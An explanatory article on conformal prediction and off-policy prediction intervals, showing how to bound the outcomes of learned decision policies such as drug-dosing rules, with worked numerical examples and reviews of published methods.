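# Guaranteed intervals for the outcomes of learned decision policies in safety-critical use

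## What a guaranteed interval promises, and what it does not

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps a situation to an action, such as a drug dose for a patient, a motion for a robot arm or a path for a car. Where a bad action can injure someone, the people responsible want to know how the policy's actions will turn out, before they release it and while it is running. Statistical methods can give them several kinds of guarantee, each consisting of a number or a range, a probability that it is right, and some assumptions about the data. Hospitals, engineers and regulators can use these guarantees to decide whether to deploy a policy, restrict it to certain cases, stop it or have a person step in. They first have to know which quantity the guarantee concerns, and people often get this wrong.

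### One patient and one dosing policy

For example, a proposed policy might set the drug dose for a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure based on her age, kidney function and recent readings. The outcome is the fall in her systolic pressure after a month, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). All the figures for her are invented.

The hospital wants to know how the policy does on average. The average outcome over the population of patients is the policy's value, and a confidence interval for the value is a range meant to contain that average, say a fall in blood pressure of 11 to 13 mmHg. The patient wants to know what may happen to her, which calls for a predictive interval, a range meant to contain the outcome of one new case, say a fall of 3 to 21 mmHg. The hospital's safety board wants to know how often the drug will lower a patient's blood pressure so far that they faint. The board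 needs a risk bound, an upper limit on the policy's expected loss or its failure rate, say one patient in 100.

None of these can replace the others. Suppose one policy lowers every patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg, while another lowers it by 10 in nine patients out of ten and by 30 in the tenth, enough to make that patient collapse. Both policies have a value of 12, so more data on the average cannot distinguish them. With 100 patients, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the uneven policy runs from about 10.8 to 13.2. With 10,000 patients, it runs from about 11.9 to 12.1, which contains the average but no individual patient's outcome.

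A predictive interval cannot shrink in this way, because extra data make its ends more precise but do not reduce the spread of outcomes among patients. But a valid 90 per cent predictive interval can still leave out one patient in ten, and that patient could be the one who faints, so the safety board still needs its risk bound.

Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for the data at hand or only as the data grow without limit. Suppose that 50 patients have tried the policy and none has fainted. The textbook interval for a failure rate adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. Both are zero here, so the interval is the single point zero, which is useless at 50 patients even though the formula is correct in the limit. An exact calculation instead finds the highest true rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of 50 clean cases in a row. This gives a finite-sample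 bound of 5.8 per cent, which is unimpressive but valid for 50 patients.

Risk bounds of this kind can also be used to choose a system's settings. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) consider a predictor with a parameter that, when increased, makes the prediction sets larger and so lowers the expected loss. They compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss for each value of the parameter, then pick the smallest value for which the bound is below the user's limit at that value and every larger one. With high probability over the draw of the calibration data, the true expected loss at the chosen value is below the limit. The proof assumes that the loss never rises as the parameter increases and that the calibration data and new cases come from the same distribution, but it does not assume that the underlying model is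 accurate.

### Nineteen errors and a threshold

The predictive interval also has a simple finite-sample construction, called conformal prediction. It uses any model's errors on held-out data to build intervals (or sets, when the outcome is a category) with guaranteed coverage. Coverage is the probability that the interval or set contains the true outcome. The usual variant is split conformal prediction.

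We first fit a model that predicts the fall in blood pressure under the policy. For calibration data, we use 19 other patients whom the policy has dosed, whose outcomes are known, and who played no part in the fitting. For each of them, we compute the absolute error, which is the distance between the predicted fall and the real one. We sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest and take the 18th, say 9 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for the new patient, we report 12 plus or minus 9, an interval of 3 to 21 mmHg with 90 per cent coverage.

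Why the 18th? Imagine that the new patient's outcome is already in, so that there are 20 errors, hers among them. If nothing distinguishes her from the other 19 as far as the order of the cases goes, her error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Her outcome lies inside the interval exactly when her error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19. That happens when at most 17 of the other errors are smaller than hers, in other words when hers ranks 18th or lower among the 20. The chance is 18 in 20. (Ties between errors can only raise it.)

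For n calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, the rule is to multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the error with that rank, counting from the smallest. The extra 1 accounts for the new patient, and it matters when there are few calibration cases. With 10 cases, the rule gives the 10th smallest error and coverage of 10 in 11, or 91 per cent. Leaving out the extra 1 would give the 9th smallest error and coverage of only 9 in 11, or 82 per cent. With 8 cases, the rule requires the 9th smallest of 8 errors, which does not exist. The threshold is then infinite and the interval is the whole number line, because 8 cases are too few to guarantee 90 per cent coverage with a finite interval. When there are no ties, the average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), which limits how overcautious the method can be.

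The argument assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a fixed population satisfy this assumption. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model and a small sample. However, a poor model has large errors, which make the interval wide.

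Exchangeability is easy to lose, though. The clinic may start to admit sicker patients, or the drug's supplier may change. An analyst may fit two models, keep the one with the lower error on the calibration patients, and reuse those patients to set the threshold. The guarantee then lapses, because the analyst has already used those patients to choose the model. If doctors rather than the policy chose the doses in the records, the recorded errors reflect the doctors' dosing, and the analyst has to reweight the cases before applying them to the new policy.

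The interval's width can also vary between patients. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that divides each error by a second model's estimate of how hard the case is to predict. Multiplying the 18th smallest of these scaled errors by the estimate for a new patient gives the margin on either side of the prediction, so patients whose outcomes are harder to predict get wider intervals. The ranking argument still holds because it applies to any score that the analyst fixed without looking at the calibration data.

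### Three readings of 90 per cent

The ranking argument proves marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over both new cases and draws of the calibration data. Suppose we draw 19 calibration patients and one new patient, compute an interval for the new patient's outcome, and repeat this with 20 different patients each time. The interval will contain the outcome in at least 90 per cent of repetitions.

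In practice, a clinic calibrates once, sets the threshold at 9 mmHg, and uses it for the next thousand patients. It cares about the share of those patients whose outcomes fall inside their intervals, given the 19 calibration errors it happened to get. This share is called calibration-conditional coverage. If the 19 calibration patients were unusually predictable, the threshold is too small, and coverage stays too low for as long as the clinic uses it.

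The true coverage of a threshold calibrated on 19 patients varies around 90 per cent, and its distribution is known exactly if the cases are independent draws from one population and no errors are tied. Each error's percentile in the true distribution of errors is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 18th smallest error, so its coverage is the 18th smallest of 19 independent uniform numbers, which follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. The mean is 0.9, as the guarantee requires. Coverage falls below a level x when at least 18 of the 19 percentiles do, which has probability x¹⁸ × (19 − 18x). This probability is 0.198 at x = 0.85, so about one clinic in five that calibrates on 19 patients will have true coverage under 85 per cent. About one in twelve will have coverage under 80 per cent.

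With 1,000 calibration patients the threshold is the 901st smallest error and the parameters are 901 and 100. The standard deviation of coverage drops from 6.5 percentage points to just under 1. Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage then typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent, and they recommend about 1,000 cases as enough for most purposes. The same beta distribution gives the figures in between:

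| Calibration cases | Error used as threshold | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest | 20% | 11% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | under 0.001% | practically nil |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the beta distribution, and that the lower tail gives the probability of an unlucky calibration set, one whose coverage falls well below that mean. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that the beta distribution also requires the cases to be independent draws, whereas the ranking argument needs only exchangeability. Without independence, the calibration errors may all be off in the same direction, and adding more cases would not bring them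 closer to the truth.

A clinic that wants a guarantee for its own threshold can get one by choosing a larger error. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) showed how to state this guarantee with two numbers, for example a 95 per cent probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that coverage is at least 90 per cent. With 1,000 cases, this means taking the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st, which is a small change. With 19 cases it is impossible, because even the largest error leaves a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9 to the power 19) that coverage is under 90 per cent. The guarantee requires at least 29 cases, and with exactly 29 the clinic must use the largest error.

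### The complaint from medicine

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues discuss this difference in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025). They object to the common claim that conformal prediction works for calibration sets of any size. The claim is true of marginal coverage, they write, but marginal coverage assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, which clinics will not collect. A clinician who hears that the guarantee holds at any sample size may conclude that 10 calibration cases are enough.

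They tested the point on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, calibrated it repeatedly on small, separate sets, and measured each calibration's coverage on other images. Average coverage was above the 90 per cent target, consistent with the theory. But with 10 calibration images, 19 per cent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 per cent, and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

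These numbers confirm the theory. For 10 cases, the beta distribution gives a 19.7 per cent chance (0.85 to the power 10) that coverage falls below 85 per cent, and the experiment found 19 per cent. Kladny and colleagues accept the mathematics of conformal prediction but criticise people who quote the wrong theorem from it, and this criticism seems right. They prefer Vovk's guarantee, which applies to the calibration set in hand. They explicitly exempt risk-controlling prediction sets and related methods, which makes sense because those methods already bound the loss with high probability over the calibration data.

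Two of their statements are a little too strong. They write that the marginal guarantee has no implications for a single calibration set, but it has weak ones. If the average miss rate over calibration sets is at most 10 per cent, then at most one set in five can have a miss rate of 50 per cent or more. They also say that the guarantee they prefer becomes informative only for very large calibration sets, but that depends on how much coverage one needs. With 200 cases, standard calibration gives 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 86 per cent, which many clinics could accept. Some of the pessimism may come from the simplified formula in Vovk's paper, which he calls somewhat crude. For 200 cases it gives 81 per cent where the exact calculation gives 86, and for 19 cases it gives 62 where the exact one gives 77.

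Aeronautical engineers have made the same complaint. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study fast learned substitutes for simulations that need a lot of computation, such as simulations of the pressures over an aircraft's surface. Engineers need to know the error in each region of the aircraft separately, and some regions have very few simulated points even when the whole data set is large. The researchers too propose replacing the statement about average coverage with a probabilistic statement about the one predictor that will be used. With large calibration sets, their version converges to the standard one.

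A clinic can check its coverage on later patients, but the check is also noisy. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that finite samples affect the result twice, first in the calibration set, which determines the true coverage, and again in the test set, which adds noise to the measurement of it. If true coverage is exactly 90 per cent, a check on 100 patients will commonly show anything from 84 to 96 per cent.

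### Why nobody can promise it for this patient

The 58-year-old patient would instead like 90 per cent to mean that, for someone with her age, kidneys and readings, the interval is right nine times in ten. This is conditional coverage, and marginal coverage does not imply it, however large the calibration set. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients what fall in blood pressure to expect. The doctor's statements may be right for 95 per cent of all patients and for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that confuse the two kinds of coverage by describing ordinary conformal intervals as personalized.

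No method can guarantee conditional coverage from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution of the data, unless it gives useless answers. Vovk's 2012 paper proves this by adapting an argument of Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a shorter proof, which goes roughly like this.

Suppose a method guarantees 90 per cent coverage for every patient profile, whatever the distribution. Take one exact profile, with age, kidney function and readings measured so finely that no two patients ever match, and any outcome, however absurd, such as a fall of 500 mmHg. Imagine a second world identical to ours except that, very rarely, a patient with exactly this profile appears and has exactly this outcome. In that world, patients with the profile never have any other outcome. The method guarantees coverage there too, so its interval for the profile must include a fall of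 500 mmHg with probability at least 90 per cent.

But the method has only a finite data set. If the strange patient is rare enough, a data set from the second world will almost certainly contain no such patient and will look just like one from ours. The method's interval must therefore include a fall of 500 with probability 90 per cent in our world as well. The choice of 500 was arbitrary, so the same is true of every outcome. The method is then no better than one that ignores the data and reports the entire number line nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. If the outcome has natural limits, as blood pressure does, the interval must on average fill at least nine tenths of the range between them.

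The result is strong because it applies to every distribution with continuous features, including smooth and well-behaved ones. A method that guards against strange distributions must give wider intervals even when the actual distribution is well behaved. Asking for a slightly weaker guarantee hardly helps. Barber and colleagues considered 95 per cent coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including subgroups nobody has thought to specify. They proved that no method can give essentially narrower intervals on average than the trivial solution, which is to demand 99.5 per cent coverage overall and accept very wide intervals.

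A useful guarantee for an individual patient requires some assumption about the data. If outcomes change smoothly with patients' features, for example, similar patients carry information about her. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical result. Its method combines an estimate of the noise in the outcomes with an estimate of the uncertainty in the model itself. The paper proves that coverage at each fixed patient profile approaches the target as the training, validation and calibration data all grow without limit, provided that the underlying models converge to the truth. This is a reason to expect good behaviour from a large data set, but it does not guarantee the 58-year-old any particular level of coverage with the finite data available today.

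### Coverage by group

A guarantee is also possible for groups smaller than the whole population but larger than a single patient. The analyst chooses a few groups in advance, for example patients under 25, from 25 to 65, and over 65, then sorts each group's calibration errors separately and sets a separate threshold for each group. The ranking argument applies within each group as before, so the 90 per cent guarantee holds for each group separately.

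Vovk's paper gives a measured example, though for e-mail rather than patients. He ran a spam filter with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent on a public collection of 4,601 messages, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random splits, the error rate averaged 5.75 per cent overall, but 3.6 per cent for genuine mail and 9.1 per cent for spam. When he used a separate threshold for each class, the two rates became 5.1 and 5.2 per cent.

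Guaranteeing coverage separately for each group requires more data. Splitting 1,000 calibration patients into ten equal groups leaves 100 in each, and with 100 cases the chance that true coverage in a given group is below 85 per cent rises to between 5 and 6 per cent. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall much below 100 cases. A group with 8 or fewer cases gets an infinite interval at the 90 per cent level. The guarantee is also still an average within the group. A 58-year-old woman with failing kidneys is in the middle age band with many people whose kidneys are healthy, and her coverage may be well below theirs.

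Nobody can guarantee that such pockets are absent, so the practical course is to look for them. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a classifier to predict, from a patient's features, whether the interval will contain her outcome. If coverage were 90 per cent for every patient, no classifier could do better than predicting 90 per cent every time. A classifier that does better on new cases has found patients for whom the interval fails too often or too rarely, and the size of its improvement gives a lower bound on how uneven the coverage is. If it does no better, coverage could still be uneven in ways that a stronger classifier or more data might reveal.

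## Predicting the outcomes of an untried policy from old records

A hospital that wants an interval for a new dosing policy usually has no patients whom the policy has dosed. It has records of patients whom its doctors dosed. Judging a new policy from such records is off-policy evaluation. The new policy is the target policy, and the doctors' practice, which produced the records, is the behaviour policy. Most work on the problem estimates the target policy's value. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, instead build a predictive interval for the next patient. (A contextual bandit is a setting with one decision per case, where the decision-maker sees the features, picks an action and observes the outcome.)

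A change of policy changes how often patients get each dose, and therefore the mix of outcomes among patients with the same features. It does not affect which patients arrive or how a given patient responds to a given dose. Suppose that, among patients with the same profile as the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure, pressure falls by more than 12 mmHg in four out of five after a high dose and in one out of five after a low dose. The doctors gave each dose half the time, so half of these patients had a fall that large. Under a target policy that gives the high dose 80 per cent of the time, 68 per cent would.

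This is enough to invalidate the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, which requires the new patient's error to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. If large falls tend to go with large errors, her error is now more likely to rank near the top, and an interval whose threshold is the 18th smallest of 19 errors contains her outcome less than 90 per cent of the time.

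### Weighting the old errors

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019 for populations whose mix of patients changes, corrects for this. Imagine again that the new patient's outcome has been recorded, and that we have 20 cases without knowing which one is hers. If the policy hasn't changed, each case has a 1 in 20 chance of being hers. Under a new policy, a case that has become twice as likely as it was under the old one is also twice as likely to be hers as one whose probability hasn't changed. The ratio of a case's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one is its importance weight, w(x, y), where x is the patient's features and y is the outcome. The chance that a particular case is hers is its weight divided by the sum of all 20 weights. We therefore go up the sorted list of errors until we have passed 90 per cent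 of the total weight, rather than 90 per cent of the errors.

Taufiq and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. The analyst splits the records into a training part and a calibration part. She uses the training part to fit a model that predicts outcomes, and to estimate the behaviour policy and the probability of each outcome given the features and action. Those last two give her an estimate of w(x, y). She then computes an error and a weight for every calibration record. For a new patient, she picks a candidate outcome, computes its weight, and adds that weight to the total as if it belonged to an infinite error, because the patient's real error is unknown. The candidate goes into the interval if its own error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of the errors. She repeats this test over a grid of candidates, with 100 in the synthetic experiment below.

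The grid is necessary because the weight depends on the outcome. When only the mix of patients changes, the weight depends only on the patient's features, and one threshold per patient is enough.

The weight of a record is the probability of outcome y for a patient with features x under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the behaviour policy. Equivalently, it is an average of action ratios, where each action's ratio is the target policy's probability of taking it divided by the behaviour policy's. The average is over the actions that could have led to the record's outcome, each counted by how likely it is to have done so. In the example the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the high dose and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the low dose, so every weight lies between 0.4 and 1.6. A fall that only ever follows the high dose would have a weight of 1.6.

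### Nineteen records, reweighted

Suppose for simplicity that all 19 calibration patients share the woman's profile, so the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for each of them. Suppose also that the probability that a patient had the high dose, given the size of the fall, depends only on whether the fall was above or below 12. Of the recorded patients with falls above 12, 80 per cent had the high dose, so the weight of each of their records is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. Of those with falls below 12, 20 per cent had the high dose, so the weight is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.64.

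Suppose pressure fell by more than 12 mmHg in 11 patients and by less than that in 8. Their weights add up to 20.08. The two largest errors are 9 and 14 mmHg, from patients whose pressure fell by 21 and 26 mmHg.

A candidate fall of 24 mmHg for the new patient has a weight of 1.36, which brings the total to 21.44. At most a tenth of that total, 2.14, may lie above the threshold, and the candidate's own 1.36 already counts towards this limit. Adding the patient with the error of 14 would bring the weight above the threshold to 2.72, which is too much, so the threshold is 14. The candidate's error is 12, so the candidate is kept. A candidate of no fall has a weight of 0.64, which makes the total 20.72 and the limit 2.07. The patient with the error of 14 now fits above the threshold (0.64 + 1.36 = 2.00), so the threshold drops to 9. The candidate's error is again 12, so the candidate is excluded.

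Over the whole grid, the interval runs from 3 to 26 mmHg. Ordinary conformal prediction would give 3 to 21 mmHg from the same 19 records. Only the upper limit is different, and it is higher, which is also the direction the new policy moves the outcomes.

When the two policies have little in common, the interval can become unbounded. With these 19 records, any candidate whose weight exceeds about 2.2 uses up the whole allowance and goes into the interval whatever its error. If the doctors had given the high dose to only one such patient in 100, the action ratio for that dose would be 80, and a fall above 12 would have a weight of 3.3. Every fall above 12 would then pass the test, however large, and the interval would have no upper end. This is appropriate, because the records would contain almost no patients on the high dose. If the doctors had never given it, the ratio would not exist and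 there would be no guarantee. Everything in this section therefore depends on overlap, the condition that the behaviour policy sometimes took every action the target policy would take.

### Ninety per cent, less an unknown amount

If the analyst knows the weights exactly, the interval contains the next patient's outcome under the target policy with at least 90 per cent probability, for any number of records. This guarantee is marginal and requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) explains that in a clinic this means the data must capture all the information that clinicians used to choose treatments.

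In practice, nobody knows the weights exactly. Even in a randomised trial, where the hospital set the dose probabilities itself, w(x, y) depends on how outcomes follow from doses, which the hospital is still trying to find out. Taufiq and colleagues prove that with estimated weights the guaranteed coverage drops by half the expected absolute error in the weights under the behaviour policy. True weights average 1. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, a 90 per cent interval is guaranteed to cover only 85 per cent of outcomes. The theorem holds for finite samples, but the analyst cannot compute the drop without the true weights, so she cannot say how far below 90 per cent the guarantee falls.

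An analyst who has already fitted a model of the outcomes could produce intervals more simply, by drawing doses from the target policy, drawing outcomes from the model, and reporting the middle 90 per cent of them, but the coverage would be only as good as the model. If the model understated the spread of outcomes by half, the intervals would be half as wide as they should be, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it. In the weighted method, the width comes from real errors on held-out patients, and the outcome model enters only through a ratio, so mistakes that affect the numerator and denominator equally cancel. Taufiq and colleagues construct a case in which the fitted outcome model is wrong but the weights are exactly right. If the target policy is the same as the behaviour policy, all the weights are 1 however bad the model is.

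This protection weakens as the policies become more different. They also show that if every fitted probability is within a factor Γ of the true one, coverage falls by at most Γ² − 1. A model that is within 5 per cent everywhere could still lose up to about 10 percentage points of coverage, and few outcome models are that accurate. They present the greater robustness of their method as a hypothesis, which they then test.

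### Two experiments, neither of them on patients

The first test used synthetic data with one feature and four possible actions. The outcome was the feature multiplied by the number of the action (1 to 4), plus noise. Each range of the feature had one preferred action, which the behaviour policy took 10 per cent of the time and the target policies took 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the time. Taufiq and colleagues used 1,000 training points and 5,000 calibration points, and averaged the results over 10 runs. Each cell gives the coverage, for a target of 90 per cent, and then the average length of the interval.

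| Method | Preferred action 10% (no change) | Preferred action 40% | Preferred action 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 90%, 9.1 | 90%, 9.5 | 91%, 10.0 |
| Unadjusted conformal | 90%, 9.0 | 87%, 9.0 | 85%, 9.0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 89%, 24.1 | 91%, 33.0 | 94%, 43.1 |
| Outcome model alone | 90%, 8.8 | 88%, 8.9 | 87%, 8.3 |

Unadjusted conformal prediction ignores the target policy, so its intervals stay the same length, and by the last column they miss 15 per cent of outcomes instead of 10. Weighted conformal prediction maintains its coverage by widening its intervals by about a tenth. Weighted importance sampling reweights the recorded outcomes by the action ratios and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the whole pool. It mostly reaches the target coverage, but it gives every case the same interval, which is 2.7 times as long as the weighted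 conformal one when the policies are the same and 4.3 times as long when they differ most.

With exact weights instead of estimated ones, coverage was 90 per cent in every column and the intervals were slightly shorter, so estimating the weights worsened the results only slightly. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because the fitted outcome model and the true one were both normal distributions.

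A harder version of the experiment used a continuous action, such as a dose in milligrams. The behaviour policy drew actions from a normal distribution, and the target policies shifted that distribution by up to two and a half standard deviations. Unadjusted conformal prediction covered 82 per cent of outcomes at a shift of one standard deviation and 60 per cent at a shift of two. The weighted method with exact weights covered 96 per cent at a shift of two, with intervals 60 per cent longer than with no shift. With estimated weights, coverage reportedly fell short at the largest shifts because few training records lay in the region where the target policy acts and the estimated weights were poor. The deduction for estimated weights is therefore large when the new policy differs most from the old one.

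The second main experiment used data from Microsoft's search engine, with 30,000 user-website pairs, each with a relevance score from 0 to 4. Taufiq and colleagues sampled five websites for each user, and the action was to recommend one of them. They trained a classifier to predict relevance. The behaviour policy recommended the classifier's top choice half the time, and the target policies did so between 50 and 10 per cent of the time. The weighted method's coverage stayed between 89 and 91 per cent. Unadjusted conformal prediction was conservative here, with coverage rising from 91 to 96 per cent as the target policies diverged from the behaviour policy.

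An analyst who ignores a change of policy therefore cannot assume that the error will go in a particular direction. On six standard classification data sets, recast as decision problems in the same paper, unadjusted coverage ranged from 81 to 99 per cent, depending on which way the target policy had moved. The weighted method's coverage stayed between 90 and 95 per cent.

In a test on 5,000 cases from the Microsoft data, reported in an appendix, overall coverage was 89.6 per cent, but it was 53 per cent for recommendations whose relevance turned out to be 1 and 70 per cent for those with a relevance of 0. Nearly four fifths of the cases had the top score of 4, and good coverage of those cases made up for the failures elsewhere. This result deserves more attention than its place in an appendix suggests, because in a hospital the rare bad outcomes matter most. With a separate threshold for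 each outcome level, coverage rose to between 96 and 100 per cent for the four lower scores and fell from 95 to 93 per cent for the top one. The drawback is that overall coverage rose to 94 per cent, which means larger sets.

One experiment used synthetic data and the other used website recommendations, so neither was a safety-critical deployment. In both, the researchers wrote the behaviour policy themselves, so they knew that there was overlap and that no hidden factor had influenced the actions. They did not use the intervals to make any decisions. Before releasing a new policy, a hospital could use the intervals to withhold it from any patient whose interval reaches down to a dangerous blood pressure. But the 90 per cent guarantee applies to all patients together, not to the group that remains after this selection.

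### Keeping some records and discarding the rest

The weak point of the method is the outcome model used to compute the weights. Taufiq and colleagues suggest replacing it with a regression that predicts the action ratio directly from the features and the outcome, but they leave this for future work. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid the problem by selecting a subset of the old records whose outcomes are distributed as if the target policy had produced them.

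An obvious way to predict a policy's outcomes from old records fails because it leaves the doctors' preference in the data. The method draws an action from the target policy for each record and keeps the record if the doctor took the same action. Suppose the doctors gave the high dose to 25 per cent of patients and the target policy would give it to 80 per cent. The method then keeps 80 per cent of the high-dose records and 20 per cent of the low-dose ones. Of every 1,000 records, it keeps 200 with the high dose and 150 with the low dose, so the high dose makes up 57 per cent of the subset instead of 80.

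Zhang and colleagues draw the matching action from a third policy, which they call a pseudo policy. Its probabilities are proportional to the action ratios, here 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 for the high dose and 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 for the low dose. Scaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. Of 1,000 records, the procedure keeps about 231 with the high dose and 58 with the low dose, which is the 80 to 20 mix that the target policy would produce.

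The subset still has the wrong mix of patients, because those for whom the two policies disagree strongly are less likely to stay in it. Weighted conformal prediction in its original form corrects this with weights that depend only on the patient's features and the two policies. The hospital knows these weights exactly if it knows the behaviour policy, as in a randomised trial, and the full coverage guarantee then holds for any sample size. If it has to estimate the behaviour policy, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

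This is an advantage over the method of Taufiq and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the outcome model in simulations, the earlier method's intervals no longer had the intended coverage, even in the four-action setting from its own paper, while their own intervals still did. However, Zhang and colleagues' method discards data, 711 of 1,000 records in the example. To address this, they suggest either using all the records, each weighted by its chance of selection, or repeating the selection up to 100 times and combining the resulting intervals. Their method also needs a finite list of actions, so it cannot handle a continuous dose.

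They also tested the method on real outcomes. A company with a short-video app had run an experiment on two million daily users, in which some users saw a pop-up window recommending the search function. The task was to predict how often a user would search under a policy that showed the pop-up only to some people. The company had set the probabilities of showing the pop-up, so the behaviour policy was known. Four variants of the method, each aiming for 90 per cent coverage, produced intervals that contained the outcomes of between 89.6 and 91.0 per cent of held-out users. Showing a pop-up is very different from choosing a drug dose, but this evidence comes from people who actually received different treatments.

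#### A guarantee for the records in hand

All the guarantees so far are marginal, so they do not settle how well the intervals from one hospital's own archive will do. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, provide the kind of two-number guarantee that Vovk described for ordinary conformal prediction, such as 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 90 per cent. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

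They also select records by rejection sampling. The analyst finds the largest possible action ratio and keeps each record with a probability equal to its own action ratio divided by that maximum. In the first example, with doctors at 50/50 and a target policy at 80/20, the largest ratio is 1.6, so she keeps every high-dose record and, on average, one low-dose record in four. From 1,000 records she has 625 left on average, and about 80 per cent of them are high-dose. The selected records have exactly the same distribution as a random sample collected under the target policy, including the mix of patients, so they don't need weighting.

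She then picks the threshold by the usual binomial calculation. She finds the largest number of misses among the calibration records that would still let her conclude, at the chosen confidence, that the true miss rate is under 10 per cent, and sets the threshold so that exactly that many records fall outside. Any such guarantee at 95 per cent confidence and 90 per cent coverage requires at least 29 calibration records. To have that many after selection, she needs to start with about 47 records if the largest ratio is 1.6, and about 2,300 if it is 80, not counting those used to fit the model.

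Unlike the pseudo policy, rejection sampling works for continuous doses, provided that the action ratio has an upper limit. The ratio has no upper limit in the sideways-shift experiment of Taufiq and colleagues, so rejection sampling could not be used there. If the hospital has to estimate the behaviour policy, the miss rate in the guarantee rises by the average absolute error in the estimated action ratios, which is again unknown.

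Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 records each, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. The true outcomes followed a mixture of two normal distributions, but the method of Taufiq and colleagues used a single fitted normal distribution and generally missed the target. This seems to me the most serious evidence against estimating w(x, y) from a fitted density, because any hospital might make such a mild mistake in an outcome model. Rejection sampling with an ordinary conformal threshold reached the target in most runs, and the binomial threshold gave control over how often it did so. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent lengthened the intervals only moderately.

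### When one decision follows another

Most treatment involves a series of decisions. For example, a doctor adjusts the dose at every visit, and the outcome that matters comes at the end or builds up along the way. The action ratio for a whole course of treatment is the product of the ratios at each visit, which can quickly become very large or very small as the number of visits grows.

Suppose doctors choose each of two doses half the time over 20 visits, while the target policy chooses the high dose 80 per cent of the time. A patient who happened to get the high dose at every visit has a ratio of 1.6 to the power 20, or about 12,000, while one who always got the low dose has a ratio of about one hundred-millionth. Nearly all the weight falls on a few records, so 5,000 records carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones, even though the two policies differ only moderately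 at any single visit.

Selecting records runs into the same problem. The sequential version of the method of Zhang and colleagues keeps a record only if the pseudo policy matches the doctor's choice at every stage. In the example with doctors at 25/75, it keeps 29 per cent of records for one decision, 2.4 per cent for three, and 0.2 per cent, or two records in 1,000, for five. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which earlier work named the "curse of horizon", and say that it cannot be removed without further assumptions about the data. In simulations with 2,000 records and up to five stages, coverage was generally near the target. Using all the records with weights helped a good deal once the selected subset became small.

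*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the weighted method of Taufiq and colleagues to Markov decision processes, which are models of sequential decisions where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The outcome y is the total reward over a fixed number of steps. The weight is the product of action ratios, averaged over all sequences that start in the same state and end with the same total. The proof covers the total reward of one new run, so the method gives a predictive interval, not a confidence interval for an average, although the paper describes its target as the value of the policy.

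The coverage theorem carries over unchanged, but the weights have to be estimated differently. Simulating trajectories from a fitted model, which worked for single decisions, failed here because almost no simulated run ends with exactly the right total reward. The regression that Taufiq and colleagues had suggested also failed, because a neural network learns to output zero when nearly all the products are close to zero and a few are enormous. The remaining option was to average the products separately for each combination of starting state and total reward, which is feasible only when there are few of each.

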